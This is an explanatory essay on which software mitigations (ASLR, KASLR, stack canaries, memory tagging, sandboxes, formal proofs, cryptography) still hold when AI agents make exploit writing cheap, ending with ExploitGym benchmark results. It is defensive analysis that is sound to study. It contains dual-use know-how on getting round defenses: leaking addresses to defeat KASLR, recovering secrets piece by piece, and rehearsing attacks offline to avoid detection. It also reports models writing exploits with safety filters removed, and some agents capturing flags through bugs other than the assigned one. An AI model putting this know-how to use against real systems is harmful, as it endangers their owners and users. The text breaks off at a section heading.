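# Which software mitigations still hold when attacker effort becomes nearly free

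## What mitigations are and why they raise an attacker's costs

In computer security, a mitigation is a defense that leaves a bug in a program but makes it harder or impossible for an attacker to use. Phones, browsers and operating systems have many of them. Engineers designed most of these defenses when an attack took weeks of scarce expert labor, and part of the defenses' value was that they added to that labor. AI agents (language models that run tools and work through tasks on their own) now do much of the same work. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ExploitGym* that an agent's attempt to turn one known bug into a working attack costs about $3 to $35 on average, depending on the model. At such prices, some mitigations should lose much of their value and others very little.

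### Bugs, exploits and exploit chains

Any sizable program contains mistakes, or bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organization RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, such as handing over another user's files. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. A dangerous flaw may still be impossible to exploit, for example if it is in code that no outside input ever reaches.

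The bugs that matter most for mitigations concern memory. A running program keeps everything it works with in memory, which is like a long row of boxes, each numbered with its address. Some boxes hold data, such as the text of a message, and others hold the program's own bookkeeping, such as where in its code to continue when the current job ends. Memory corruption means reading or writing memory that the program should not touch at that point. For example, a message longer than the space reserved for it may spill into neighboring boxes, or the program may keep using boxes it has already given back. If the spilled data comes from an attacker and overwrites the bookkeeping, the attacker may be able to change what the program does next and, in the worst case, run instructions of their choosing on the victim's machine.

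Programs in C and C++ have many such bugs because these languages give the programmer direct control over memory and do not check how the programmer uses it. That makes them fast and well suited to operating systems and browsers. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, explains that developers therefore have to get every ordinary memory operation right themselves, which has proved hard in large projects. The guide cites Microsoft, which attributed 70% of its security defects from 2006 to 2018 to memory-safety bugs, and Google's Chrome team, which found the same share.

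Exploits held by attackers showed a slightly different mix of vulnerabilities. In the conference slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon counted 110 cases of memory corruption, 41 of memory mismanagement and 67 logic errors among the vulnerabilities behind 207 exploits. (The counts add up to more than 207, presumably because one exploit can use several vulnerabilities.) Most of the mitigations below do nothing against logic errors, in which the program handles its memory properly but applies the wrong rule, as when a user can skip a login check.

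An attacker often needs more than one vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the AI company Anthropic's account of tests on its own model, that a single vulnerability often allows just one forbidden action. It may let the attacker read or write the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but with all defenses on, neither gets the attacker far. Someone who can write to kernel memory but does not know where anything is stored cannot tell where to write. A separate bug that reveals an address would solve that problem. A bug that reveals a secret a mitigation relies on is called an information leak, and an exploit that needs several vulnerabilities, each to get past one defense, is called an exploit chain.

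### What each mitigation does

W^X ("write xor execute") is the rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable. It prevents an attacker from running instructions they have written into memory as data.

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places a program's code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker does not know their addresses. KASLR does the same for the kernel each time the machine starts.

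When a program calls a function, a self-contained piece of its code, it saves a return address, the place to go back to afterwards. It saves this address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds short-lived data, and an overflow there can overwrite the address. A stack canary is a secret value next to the return address. The program checks the canary before going back, and a changed value shows that the stack has been overwritten. A shadow stack is a protected second copy of the return addresses, which the processor compares with the ordinary ones.

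Control-flow integrity (CFI) covers jumps more generally by checking that they go only to destinations the program's code allows. The check can run in hardware or purely in software (Red Hat, 2022).

Memory tagging uses hardware to label each piece of memory and each pointer, the value a program uses to reach that memory. The two labels must match at every access. Because the check happens at the bad access itself, memory tagging acts earlier than a canary or CFI.

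A sandbox limits what a component can reach, in case an attacker takes control of it. Browsers run web pages' code in a sandbox. A sandbox can also be inside a program. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, has a heap sandbox in which objects refer to memory outside the sandbox through table entries instead of raw addresses. According to Wang and colleagues, a corrupted object therefore does not directly give an attacker an arbitrary address.

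Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Swift, have rules that exclude most memory corruption. They keep the bug from arising, so strictly speaking they are not mitigations, but they belong in the comparison because a vendor with a limited budget can spend it on either. In its *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, together with the National Security Agency (NSA), calls these languages the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of bug. CISA adds that other defenses need constant work, whereas code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe without upkeep. The protection still has gaps, because many of these languages let a programmer suspend the rules for a few lines, for instance to call older code in C. The NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) describes the protection as considerable but not absolute.

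### Why vendors settle for raising the price

Vendors have not managed to make mitigations unnecessary by finding and fixing every bug. In a December 2023 joint paper hosted by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, several government agencies note that memory vulnerabilities persist although manufacturers have long spent heavily on analysis, patches and training. OpenSSF judges it nearly impossible to remove all such vulnerabilities from C and C++ software in use. Rewriting everything in a safer language would take decades, and OpenSSF cites a rough estimate of $2.4 trillion. Much old code will therefore stay in service with bugs that defenders don't know about.

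Mitigations require no knowledge of the particular bug and are meant to turn a takeover into something milder. The program may still crash when someone triggers the bug, but OpenSSF considers a crash better than losing control of the system.

The economics fit in one line. An attack is worth carrying out when

V > w·h + r

where V is what success is worth to the attacker, h the hours of work, w the price of an hour, and r the cost of everything that hours of work do not guarantee. A mitigation can add to h by making the work longer. It can also add to r by making the attacker need something further, such as a second bug. While w was high, defenders had little reason to care which of the two they were raising. As w approaches zero, whatever a mitigation added to h stops counting, and additions to r count as before. Carlini and colleagues express much the same thought when they separate friction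 from hard barriers.

A longer chain also helps the defender whatever the attacker's budget, because each additional bug the attacker needs is one more that a vendor might happen to fix. Ablon and Bogart point out that a chained exploit can stop working when someone discovers just one of its components.

### What an exploit cost in human labor

RAND's study gives the best-known measurements from the time when people did all of this work, which are now dated but useful as a baseline. Ablon and Bogart obtained records from a private research group, which they call BUSBY, on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. All of the exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are ones with no public fix. For 159 exploits, the records include both the day the group found the vulnerability and the day the exploit fully worked.

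The median gap was 22 days, with a range of 1 to 955. The group finished 31% of the exploits within a week and 71% within 31 days, while 10% took more than 90 days. These are calendar days, so a long gap may include months when nobody worked on the project.

The records did not include how long it took to find each vulnerability, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the trade, whose answers averaged about a month. At a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overhead, one working day costs an employer about $805. Finding the bug and writing the exploit together take about 37 working days, or roughly $30,000 in labor per exploit, not counting failed attempts. Another team told the researchers that each of its people delivers about four working exploits a year. At the same salary and overhead, that comes to $52,500 per exploit, including failed attempts.

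Neither sum explains what exploits sold for. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of the price came from scarcity and the exploit's value to its buyer, and they mention the roughly $1 million the FBI reportedly paid to get into a single iPhone. Cheaper labor alone would have lowered such a price only slightly. It could lower prices far more by ending the scarcity, if many people can produce what only a few teams could before.

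The same records contain an early warning that mitigations may not slow a highly skilled team much. Before 2007, attackers preferred overflows on the stack, which is simpler to manipulate than the heap, the pool of memory for longer-lived data. Vendors added canaries and other stack protections, so BUSBY's developers moved to the heap, which was harder to exploit but had fewer defenses. Around 2010, heap protections reached a similar level. Ablon and Bogart report that neither the group's output of memory-corruption exploits nor the time it took to develop one changed over this period. The new defenses seem to have affected which bugs the team used more than the effort each exploit took.

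That reading needs some caution because the data come from one group and include development times only for exploits that somebody finished. They therefore omit any bug that a mitigation made worthless. The people Ablon and Bogart spoke to saw mitigations as a way to prune the easier vulnerabilities but not as "an impossible hurdle".

### What cheap labor does not buy

Labor is nearly free to an attacker when another attempt at finding a bug or writing an exploit costs so little compared with the value of success that the attacker has no reason to ration attempts. A thousand attempts at $30 each still cost $30,000, about what RAND estimates the labor for one exploit costs. A government would hardly notice that sum, but it may deter a petty thief. The work can also take less time, as Carlini and colleagues report that their model took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would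 have taken them weeks.

Even so, an attacker may still need four other things: suitable bugs, skill, a route to the target, and attempts that go unnoticed.

Extra labor can only find bugs that exist, so if a mitigation forces the attacker to find an information leak and the program has none, searching longer does not help. But cheap labor does let an attacker search longer before giving up. Human teams typically looked at a product for a week to a month, passed it to a colleague if they found nothing, and shelved it after about three months. An agent's owner can keep it searching past that point. It is uncertain how many bugs are left to find. In RAND's data, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stockpile of vulnerabilities within a year. Ablon and Bogart note that this would fit either a large supply of bugs or a small supply of very well hidden ones.

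Attacks used to require the labor of people who had spent years learning the skill. In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how that changed. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that may have been bravado, but doing it would have required real expertise. Later, "script kiddies" could run attack tools that others had written, with little understanding of how they worked. AI widens this gap between skill and ability much further. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's model for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

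The cost of expert labor limited who could attack as well as how often. Schneier adds that long professional training tends to instill an ethical code, while people who can attack without having the skill are often outsiders not bound by professional norms. Having more attackers matters when each attempt has some chance of success, because more attempts sooner or later produce one. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay objected that numbers make no difference, since defenses that stop one unskilled attacker stop them all, which is true of defenses that work every time.

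Skill has not become equally available to everyone, though. In the ExploitGym results of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, while GLM-5.1, an open model, produced 4. These results do not support Schneier's claim that small open models, which people can run on their own computers without a company's guardrails, are just as good as the leading ones.

An attacker also has to reach the vulnerable code. Ablon's slides count 71 remote exploits, which work across a network, 25 client-side ones, which typically need a person to open a page or file, and 76 local ones, which work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker without that access cannot use a local exploit, and improving the exploit does not provide the access.

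The effect of a failed attempt also depends on where it happens. In an offline search, the attacker works on a private copy of the target, where failures go unseen and use only computing time. An online attempt runs against the real target, where a failure can alert the defender and end the attack. Mitigations often turn a failed exploit into a crash, and repeated crashes give a server's operators a reason to investigate. An exploit that works offline may also fail online. One of BUSBY's slowest exploits kept working in the lab and failing in the field.

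## Theory: guessing, leaks, detection and proof

### Friction and hard barriers

The inequality V > w·h + r separates hours of work from everything else an attacker needs, but a mitigation usually adds some of both. Carlini and colleagues sort mitigations by which of these they mostly add. Some defenses, they write, "make exploitation tedious, rather than impossible", and language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect mitigations that mainly provide friction to become considerably weaker against attackers who use such models, but expect hard barriers to keep their value, giving KASLR and W^X as examples.

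Mathias Payer (2026), in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, writes more bluntly that agents "render tedious mitigations useless". Payer attributes this to feedback. In 2025, people mostly had a language model read a file and write a vulnerability report, and many of those reports described bugs that nobody could reproduce. An agent runs the program, sees whether its attempt worked and tries again. A mitigation that forces twenty rounds of adjustment may take a person days to get past, while an agent repeats the same loop twenty more times. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity, which would end the scarcity to which RAND attributed their prices.

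Both statements are judgments by people who have watched the models closely, not measurements of particular mitigations. Neither includes a test for whether a mitigation is hard to bypass or only tedious.

W^X is the easier of the two examples to classify because it involves no secret to guess, and extra hours of work do not make a data region executable. Attackers got around it by giving up on running their own instructions. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017) explains that an attacker can instead reuse code already in the program, which W^X allows to run. Control-flow integrity restricts this reuse, although attacks that stay within the permitted jumps remain possible. W^X therefore blocks one kind of attack completely, whatever the attacker's budget, but its value depends on which other attacks remain possible.

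### KASLR requires a second bug

KASLR is harder to classify. An attacker with a bug that writes to kernel memory does not learn where to write by working on that bug longer, which is presumably why Carlini and colleagues call KASLR a hard barrier. But an information leak defeats it. KASLR moves the kernel's code as one block, so the distances inside the block stay the same and a single leaked address can reveal all the others in it. Linux also randomizes several other regions of kernel memory, according to *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020), so one leak may not reveal everything an exploit needs.

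KASLR therefore forces the attacker to find a second bug, one that leaks an address, and its strength depends on how scarce such leaks are. Suppose that finding a bug that writes to kernel memory takes effort W and finding a leak takes effort L. The attacker can look for the two separately, so the whole chain takes W + L. If leaks are plentiful and agents find them with little effort, L is small and KASLR only slightly slows the attack, but it holds if the code that the attacker can reach contains no leak.

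An attacker with unlimited labor can find any usable leak that exists, so if one exists with probability s, KASLR stops a share 1 − s of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is one attack in ten if s is 90%, and nine in ten if s is 10%. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured s for a real kernel. Carlini and colleagues give some reason to think s is not low for Linux, since their model built nearly a dozen working Linux exploits from chains of two to four vulnerabilities. A leak can also come from a design flaw rather than memory corruption, as in one case where the kernel revealed an address on purpose.

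Unlike most bugs, a single unpatched leak can serve every exploit that needs a kernel address, so it weakens KASLR for the whole system. Fixing that leak can break many exploits at once, including ones the vendor has never seen. Defenders can run the same agents to look for leaks, and each leak they fix lowers s. KASLR is therefore an unusual hard barrier, because its strength depends on how much maintenance the vendor does.

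### The arithmetic of guessing

Several mitigations depend on a random secret, such as an address, a canary or a memory tag, which an attacker without a leak can sometimes guess.

A secret with b random bits has 2^b equally likely values, so one blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/2^b. If the program picks a new secret for every attempt, all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

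1 − (1 − p)^n

Memory tags are commonly 4 bits long, which gives 16 values and p = 1/16. The attacker then has about an 18% chance of succeeding within 3 attempts, 48% within 10 and 96% within 50. A 4-bit tag catches a single bad access 15 times out of 16, but an attacker who can keep trying will get past it.

Secrets quickly become harder to guess as they get longer. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* reports that KASLR on Linux has at most 9 random bits for the kernel's position, while the kernel's stack canary has up to 56. For ordinary programs, *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 random bits for the position of shared libraries (code that many programs use) on 64-bit Linux, 19 on Windows 10 and 16 on macOS. It lists only 13 bits for the heap on Linux, so some locations can be easier to guess than others on the same system. These counts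 are rough, since the effective randomness depends on the system's version and settings.

The table applies the formula to five sizes of secret, with a fresh secret for each attempt.

| Secret | Possible values | Success within 10 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tag, 4 bits | 16 | 48% | almost certain | almost certain |
| Linux kernel position, 9 bits | 512 | 1.9% | 86% | almost certain |
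| Address on older 32-bit systems, 16 bits | 65,536 | 1 in 6,600 | 1.5% | almost certain |
| Library address on 64-bit Linux, 28 bits | 268 million | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 268,000 | 0.4% |
| Stack canary, 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 1 in 7 quadrillion | 1 in 72 trillion | 1 in 72 billion |

Real attacks can be easier or harder than the table suggests. Ochoa and colleagues compare a protected program with an ideal one that crashes at every memory violation, and they measure a mitigation by the chance that an attacker gets a violation past it. With b secret bits, that chance is at most 1/2^b per attempt for a canary. For randomized addresses, it is the number of addresses that would work for the attacker divided by 2^b. If 16 addresses would work, a 28-bit secret protects only as well as a 24-bit one.

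An attack may need several correct guesses in the same attempt. With two independent 4-bit tags, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/256, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 4%. Ochoa and colleagues show that the probabilities of getting past a canary and address randomization multiply in the same way when the attacker has to defeat both together. They also find that some pairs gain nothing; for example, address randomization combined with PointGuard, a research defense that encrypts stored pointers, is no stronger in their analysis than PointGuard alone.

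The possibilities also stop multiplying if the attacker can learn the secrets one at a time. Two 16-bit secrets that must be guessed together have about 4.3 billion combinations. But if the program's behavior shows when the guess for the first secret is right, the attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses for each, or about 131,000 in all.

### How 16 bits failed

The best-known demonstration of guessing concerns computers that are now obsolete. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux system with address randomization. The exploit took 216 seconds on average. With 16 random bits, an attacker who never repeats a wrong guess needs about 32,768 guesses on average, so the attack made roughly 150 guesses a second. The search would take longer across a slow connection or against a server that handles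 few requests at once.

Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit systems the only benefit of this kind of randomization was to slow the spread of worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) a little. The restriction to 32-bit systems matters because each extra random bit doubles the search. At the same rate of guessing, going from 16 bits to 28 multiplies the average time by 4,096, from 216 seconds to a little over ten days. A 56-bit canary would take about 7.5 million years.

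Ten days is not long for a software agent, but the server would fail about 134 million times in that period, and almost any operator would notice. With a secret of this size, the server's protection depends on somebody reacting to those failures.

### Fresh secrets

A program can also choose a new secret after each crash, but against plain guessing this at most doubles the attacker's work, which equals one extra random bit. An attacker guessing a fixed secret can rule out each wrong value and needs about half of all the values on average. If the secret changes every time, ruling out values is useless, and the average rises to the full number of values. Shacham and colleagues found this limit for re-randomizing addresses and called it surprising.

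Changing a 4-bit tag between guesses modestly reduces the attacker's chance of success. Ten guesses succeed with a probability of 62.5% if the tag is fixed and 48% if it changes. After 16 guesses, the attacker is certain to have found a fixed tag but has a 36% chance of having missed a changing one.

Changing a secret between attempts matters much more when an attacker can learn the secret in pieces. Ochoa and colleagues recount an attack on instruction-set randomization, a research defense that scrambles a program's instructions with a random key. The key had 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, but researchers found a way to test it one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes take at most 1,024 guesses. A 56-bit secret tested the same way would take at most 1,792. The attack works only while the key stays the same, because a new key makes the bytes already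 learned useless.

Replacing the secret after each crash also limits how long a leaked secret stays useful. It does not help if the exploit can read the current secret and use it before the program ends, so preventing leaks matters as much as replacing secrets. Apple's memory tagging design, for example, includes measures to keep the tags secret.

### Crash limits and detection

An attacker who makes n independent guesses, each with probability p of being right, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The defender can lower p by making the secret larger, but n depends on the attacker's patience unless something else stops the attempts. For any p above zero, the probability of success approaches 100% as n grows. A defender who relies on the attacker giving up is relying on the cost of labor, which AI agents reduce.

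A crash limit caps n, the number of guesses. If a service stays down after ten crashes until someone investigates, an attacker guessing a 16-bit secret has a chance of about 1 in 6,600, however patient they are. For a 4-bit tag, the same limit leaves a 48% chance, and even a limit of three leaves 18%. Short secrets therefore need very strict limits, but anyone who can crash the program on purpose can use the limit to shut it down.

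Detection works like a crash limit with an uncertain length. Suppose that after each failed attempt the defender notices and ends the attack with probability d. An attempt then has three possible outcomes: success with probability p, discovery with probability d(1 − p), or neither, in which case the attacker is back where they started and tries again. An attacker who never gives up succeeds in the end with probability

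p / (p + d(1 − p))

This expression does not depend on the attacker's patience. With a 4-bit tag, the attacker has a 40% chance of success if the defender reacts to one failure in ten, and about a 6% chance if the defender reacts to every failure. With a 16-bit secret, reacting to only one failure in a thousand limits the attacker's chance to 1.5%. With a 28-bit secret, the same detection rate limits it to about 1 in 268,000.

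The formula favors defenders by assuming that noticing a failure ends the attack for good. In practice, programs also crash when no one is attacking them, alarms may go unread, and an attacker can come back from another address. Detection ends an attack for good only if it leads someone to fix the bug or cut off the attacker's access.

The risk also depends on whether the attacker wants one particular target or any target. If an attacker makes one attempt on each of 10,000 phones protected by a 4-bit tag, no phone crashes more than once, so a crash limit on each phone never takes effect. The attacker can expect to take control of 625 phones. The other 9,375 crash, which gives the vendor plenty of reports from which to find the bug, but perhaps only after the damage is done. With a 28-bit secret, the expected number of successes across all 10,000 phones is 0.00004.

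*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes how traditional defenses rely on attackers being unable to put in the effort to get through several layers of protection for every target. Attackers therefore had to choose between careful work on a few valuable targets and simple automated attacks on thousands. AI agents can adapt to each of thousands of targets with almost no extra effort. A layer meant to make ordinary targets too much trouble to attack no longer serves its purpose, but a long secret still protects every target that uses one.

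### Offline search and online attempts

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan asks which parts of an attack will soon depend more on computing budgets than on the number of skilled people. Heelan's two conditions are that an agent can search for a solution with suitable tools and no human help, and that it can check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions because the agent can have its own copy of the target and can test whether an exploit makes the program do something it should not be able to do. In Heelan's experiment, agents writing exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter were still finding solutions when the budget ran out.

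A third property is whether the agent can do the whole search offline, where it can fail many times and keep only the attempt that works. Heelan counts several stages of an intrusion as at least partly online, including getting in, moving between machines, staying in the network and taking data out. An attacker cannot finish the search for these stages beforehand, because part of it has to take place on the victim's machines.

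Random secrets force the attacker to do part of the work against the live target. An agent can perfect the rest of the attack on its own copy of the software, but the address or canary on the victim's machine has a different random value, which rehearsal does not reveal. If an information leak lets the exploit read the secret when it runs, the attacker can rehearse the complete attack offline until it works reliably, then use it once instead of making many guesses that are easier to detect. This is another reason why leaks are more useful to an attacker than their usual severity ratings might suggest.

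Small risks of detection can add up when an attacker has to work online. If an intrusion needs 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting the defender, the intruder finishes unnoticed about 36% of the time. At 1% per step, the figure is 82%. Running the steps faster or with less effort does not change these odds, but greater skill improves them because a skilled intruder chooses steps that attract less attention. Models could acquire that skill too.

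Heelan says the experiment gives less information about online tasks, but it would be odd to assume that agents can't learn them if they can learn to write software and run servers. Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's live systems running, because a single wrong action there, such as deleting the main database, can also be irreversible. If companies successfully sell agents that do this job, similar agents could probably work inside a victim's network. Since then, the UK's AI Security Institute has reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. This suggests that agents are good at more than isolated puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about online attempts, because researchers can restart a simulation after a failure and an intruder cannot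 restart a victim's network.

### What a proof guarantees

All the defenses so far leave the bug in place. Another approach is to prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind, so an attacker can't find one however long they search. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code behaves only as a precise mathematical specification allows. Since the specification does not allow stray memory accesses, the proof rules out memory corruption in the code it covers. Later proofs showed that the kernel, if set up correctly, keeps one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. For some processor types, the developers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler.

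The guarantee rests on assumptions, and an attacker's remaining opportunities are there:

- The hardware must behave as the proof assumes. A flaw in the processor can break a correct kernel.
- The original proof took the startup code and a small amount of hand-written low-level code to be correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or kept in check.
- The proofs apply to particular versions and settings of the kernel.
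- They do not rule out leaks through timing, where a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

Programs that run on seL4 can have as many bugs as any others. The kernel only confines the effects of those bugs, as a good sandbox does.

The main obstacle to proof has been cost. Ochoa and colleagues call it extremely expensive to guarantee that complex software has no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The seL4 kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and its proof took about 20 person-years. At the salary and overhead RAND used for exploit developers, that is about $4 million, or more than $400 per line.

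Cheap labor may help defenders write proofs. The task meets both of Heelan's conditions, because an agent can search for a proof offline and a proof checker can check the result quickly and accurately. If the cost of writing proofs falls as the cost of writing exploits has, vendors could afford proofs for much more of their code. People would still have to decide what to prove, and an agent can prove that code meets a badly chosen specification just as thoroughly as a good one.

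### Keys and the mathematics behind them

Guessing a cryptographic key involves the same arithmetic as guessing a canary, but a key has far more bits. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker with a copy of some encrypted data can test keys offline, with no crash limits or monitoring, but at a trillion guesses per second, finding the key would still take about five billion billion years on average. Even if a dollar bought a quadrillion guesses, the search would cost more than 10^23 dollars.

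That calculation covers only an attacker who tries keys one by one. An attacker may also steal the key or exploit an ordinary bug in the software that uses it. Carlini and colleagues report that their model found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries. The mathematics was sound, but mistakes in the code let an attacker forge certificates (the digital documents that vouch for a website's identity) or read encrypted messages.

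The mathematics behind cryptography can fail too. Most cryptography in use depends on a problem that many experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently, but nobody has proved that no efficient solution exists. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They write that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

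The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much easier an attack has become. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. US agencies had already said on December 2 that the discoveries affect some systems in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, on the news site The Record). Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

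The announcement complicates the distinction between friction and hard barriers. The strength of a key that nobody can guess, seemingly the hardest barrier there is, also depended on how much mathematical effort people had put into breaking the system. AI can now supply that expert labor. This makes it easier to discover that an attacker may not have to try 2^128 keys one at a time, although that search itself is no easier than before.

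The replacements are post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the standards from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in them and urged organizations to speed up the switch, starting with their most critical systems.

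AI has also been used to study these standards. In November, Anthropic shared separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, examined them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs a large quantum computer. Against the current standards, it also needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of practical reach. The attack matters because it means longer keys would add less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and considers it an open question whether improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

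CIRG advises continuing the transition and preparing for the possibility of being wrong. It encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that can quickly replace one scheme with another. Preparing early has a precedent. Carlini and colleagues point out that the competition for a new standard hash function, SHA-3, began in 2006, although its predecessor was unbroken then and remained so in April 2026.

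Unlike patching software, replacing an encryption algorithm has the limit that it protects only what people send after the change. An attacker who has already recorded encrypted traffic can keep working on it offline.

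## Experiments that switch standard defenses on and off

The most direct way to measure a mitigation is to give an AI agent the same bug twice, once with the mitigation off and once with it on. Wang and colleagues did this in May 2026 with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

### The tasks and the switches

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 come from 161 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 come from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel.

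The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the vulnerability, an input that triggers it and a private copy of the program to experiment on, so it does not have to find the bug. It does not get the fix, which would reveal the exact mistake. The agent then has two hours to break into a second copy of the program. That copy holds a random string, called a flag, which the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

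Some agents captured the flag through a different bug from the one they had been given. A second AI agent therefore judged from the record of each attempt whether the exploit used the assigned vulnerability. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent captured the flag and the judge approved. Two researchers checked the judges on 58 attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times, and in the other two it mistook an unrelated bug for the assigned one. Only a Claude judge scored the runs of Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's total may be a few exploits too high.

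Each group of tasks has two defenses that researchers can switch on or off.

| Group | Tasks | Defenses switched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | ASLR (including random placement of the program's own code), stack canaries |
| V8 | 185 | ASLR, V8 heap sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | KASLR, a restriction on user namespaces |

User namespaces are a Linux feature that gives an ordinary program some administrator-like powers within its own closed-off area. Those powers let the program use parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't. Restricting the feature can therefore put vulnerable code out of the attacker's reach, whereas KASLR relies on hiding a secret.

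Most of the 520 ordinary programs also came with debugging checks that stop a program at its first bad memory access. The checks would have prevented exploitation, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without them. Such checks usually slow a program too much for everyday use.

The researchers also had permission to run the models without the safety filters that normally block this kind of request. When they restored OpenAI's usual filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent had taken any action, and the rest never got past reconnaissance. The filters had a larger effect than any software defense in the experiment, but the researchers did not try to trick them. Such filters also offer no protection against open models.

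### Counts before and after

Wang and colleagues first ran every model on all 898 tasks with the defenses off. They then turned the defenses on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The table gives the number of working exploits before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
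| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

Turning on the defenses cut the number of working exploits across all seven models from 369 to 69, a drop of 81%. These defenses are already standard on most systems, and some are decades old, but they still stopped about seven in ten exploits by the strongest model.

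One attempt by GPT-5.4 shows what the defenses prevented. The agent received a V8 bug that seemed harmless because the triggering input failed an internal check in a debugging version of V8 but caused only an ordinary error message in the released version. In 71 minutes and for $15.80, the agent found out why the check had failed, used the bug to take control of the program, and captured the flag. When Wang and colleagues turned the defenses back on, the agent could no longer do this. ASLR kept it from reliably working out addresses, and sandboxing blocked later steps.

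The table also suggests that the defenses work less well against stronger models, which kept a larger share of their exploits when defenses were on. The tested versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are dated seven weeks apart. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of exploits rose from 54 to 120 with defenses off and from 3 to 21 with defenses on. A defender who had tested only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the defenses stopped nearly everything.

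In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of its part in the tests, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that they expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they are right, the top row of the table is a better guide for defenders than the average of all seven.

The four weakest models had only 38 exploits between them, and none survived the defenses. If each exploit had a 5% chance of surviving, about GPT-5.4's rate, there would still be a 14% chance that none would survive. So these models may be no worse against defenses than GPT-5.4, although they are almost certainly worse than Mythos Preview.

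### Where the strongest models differed

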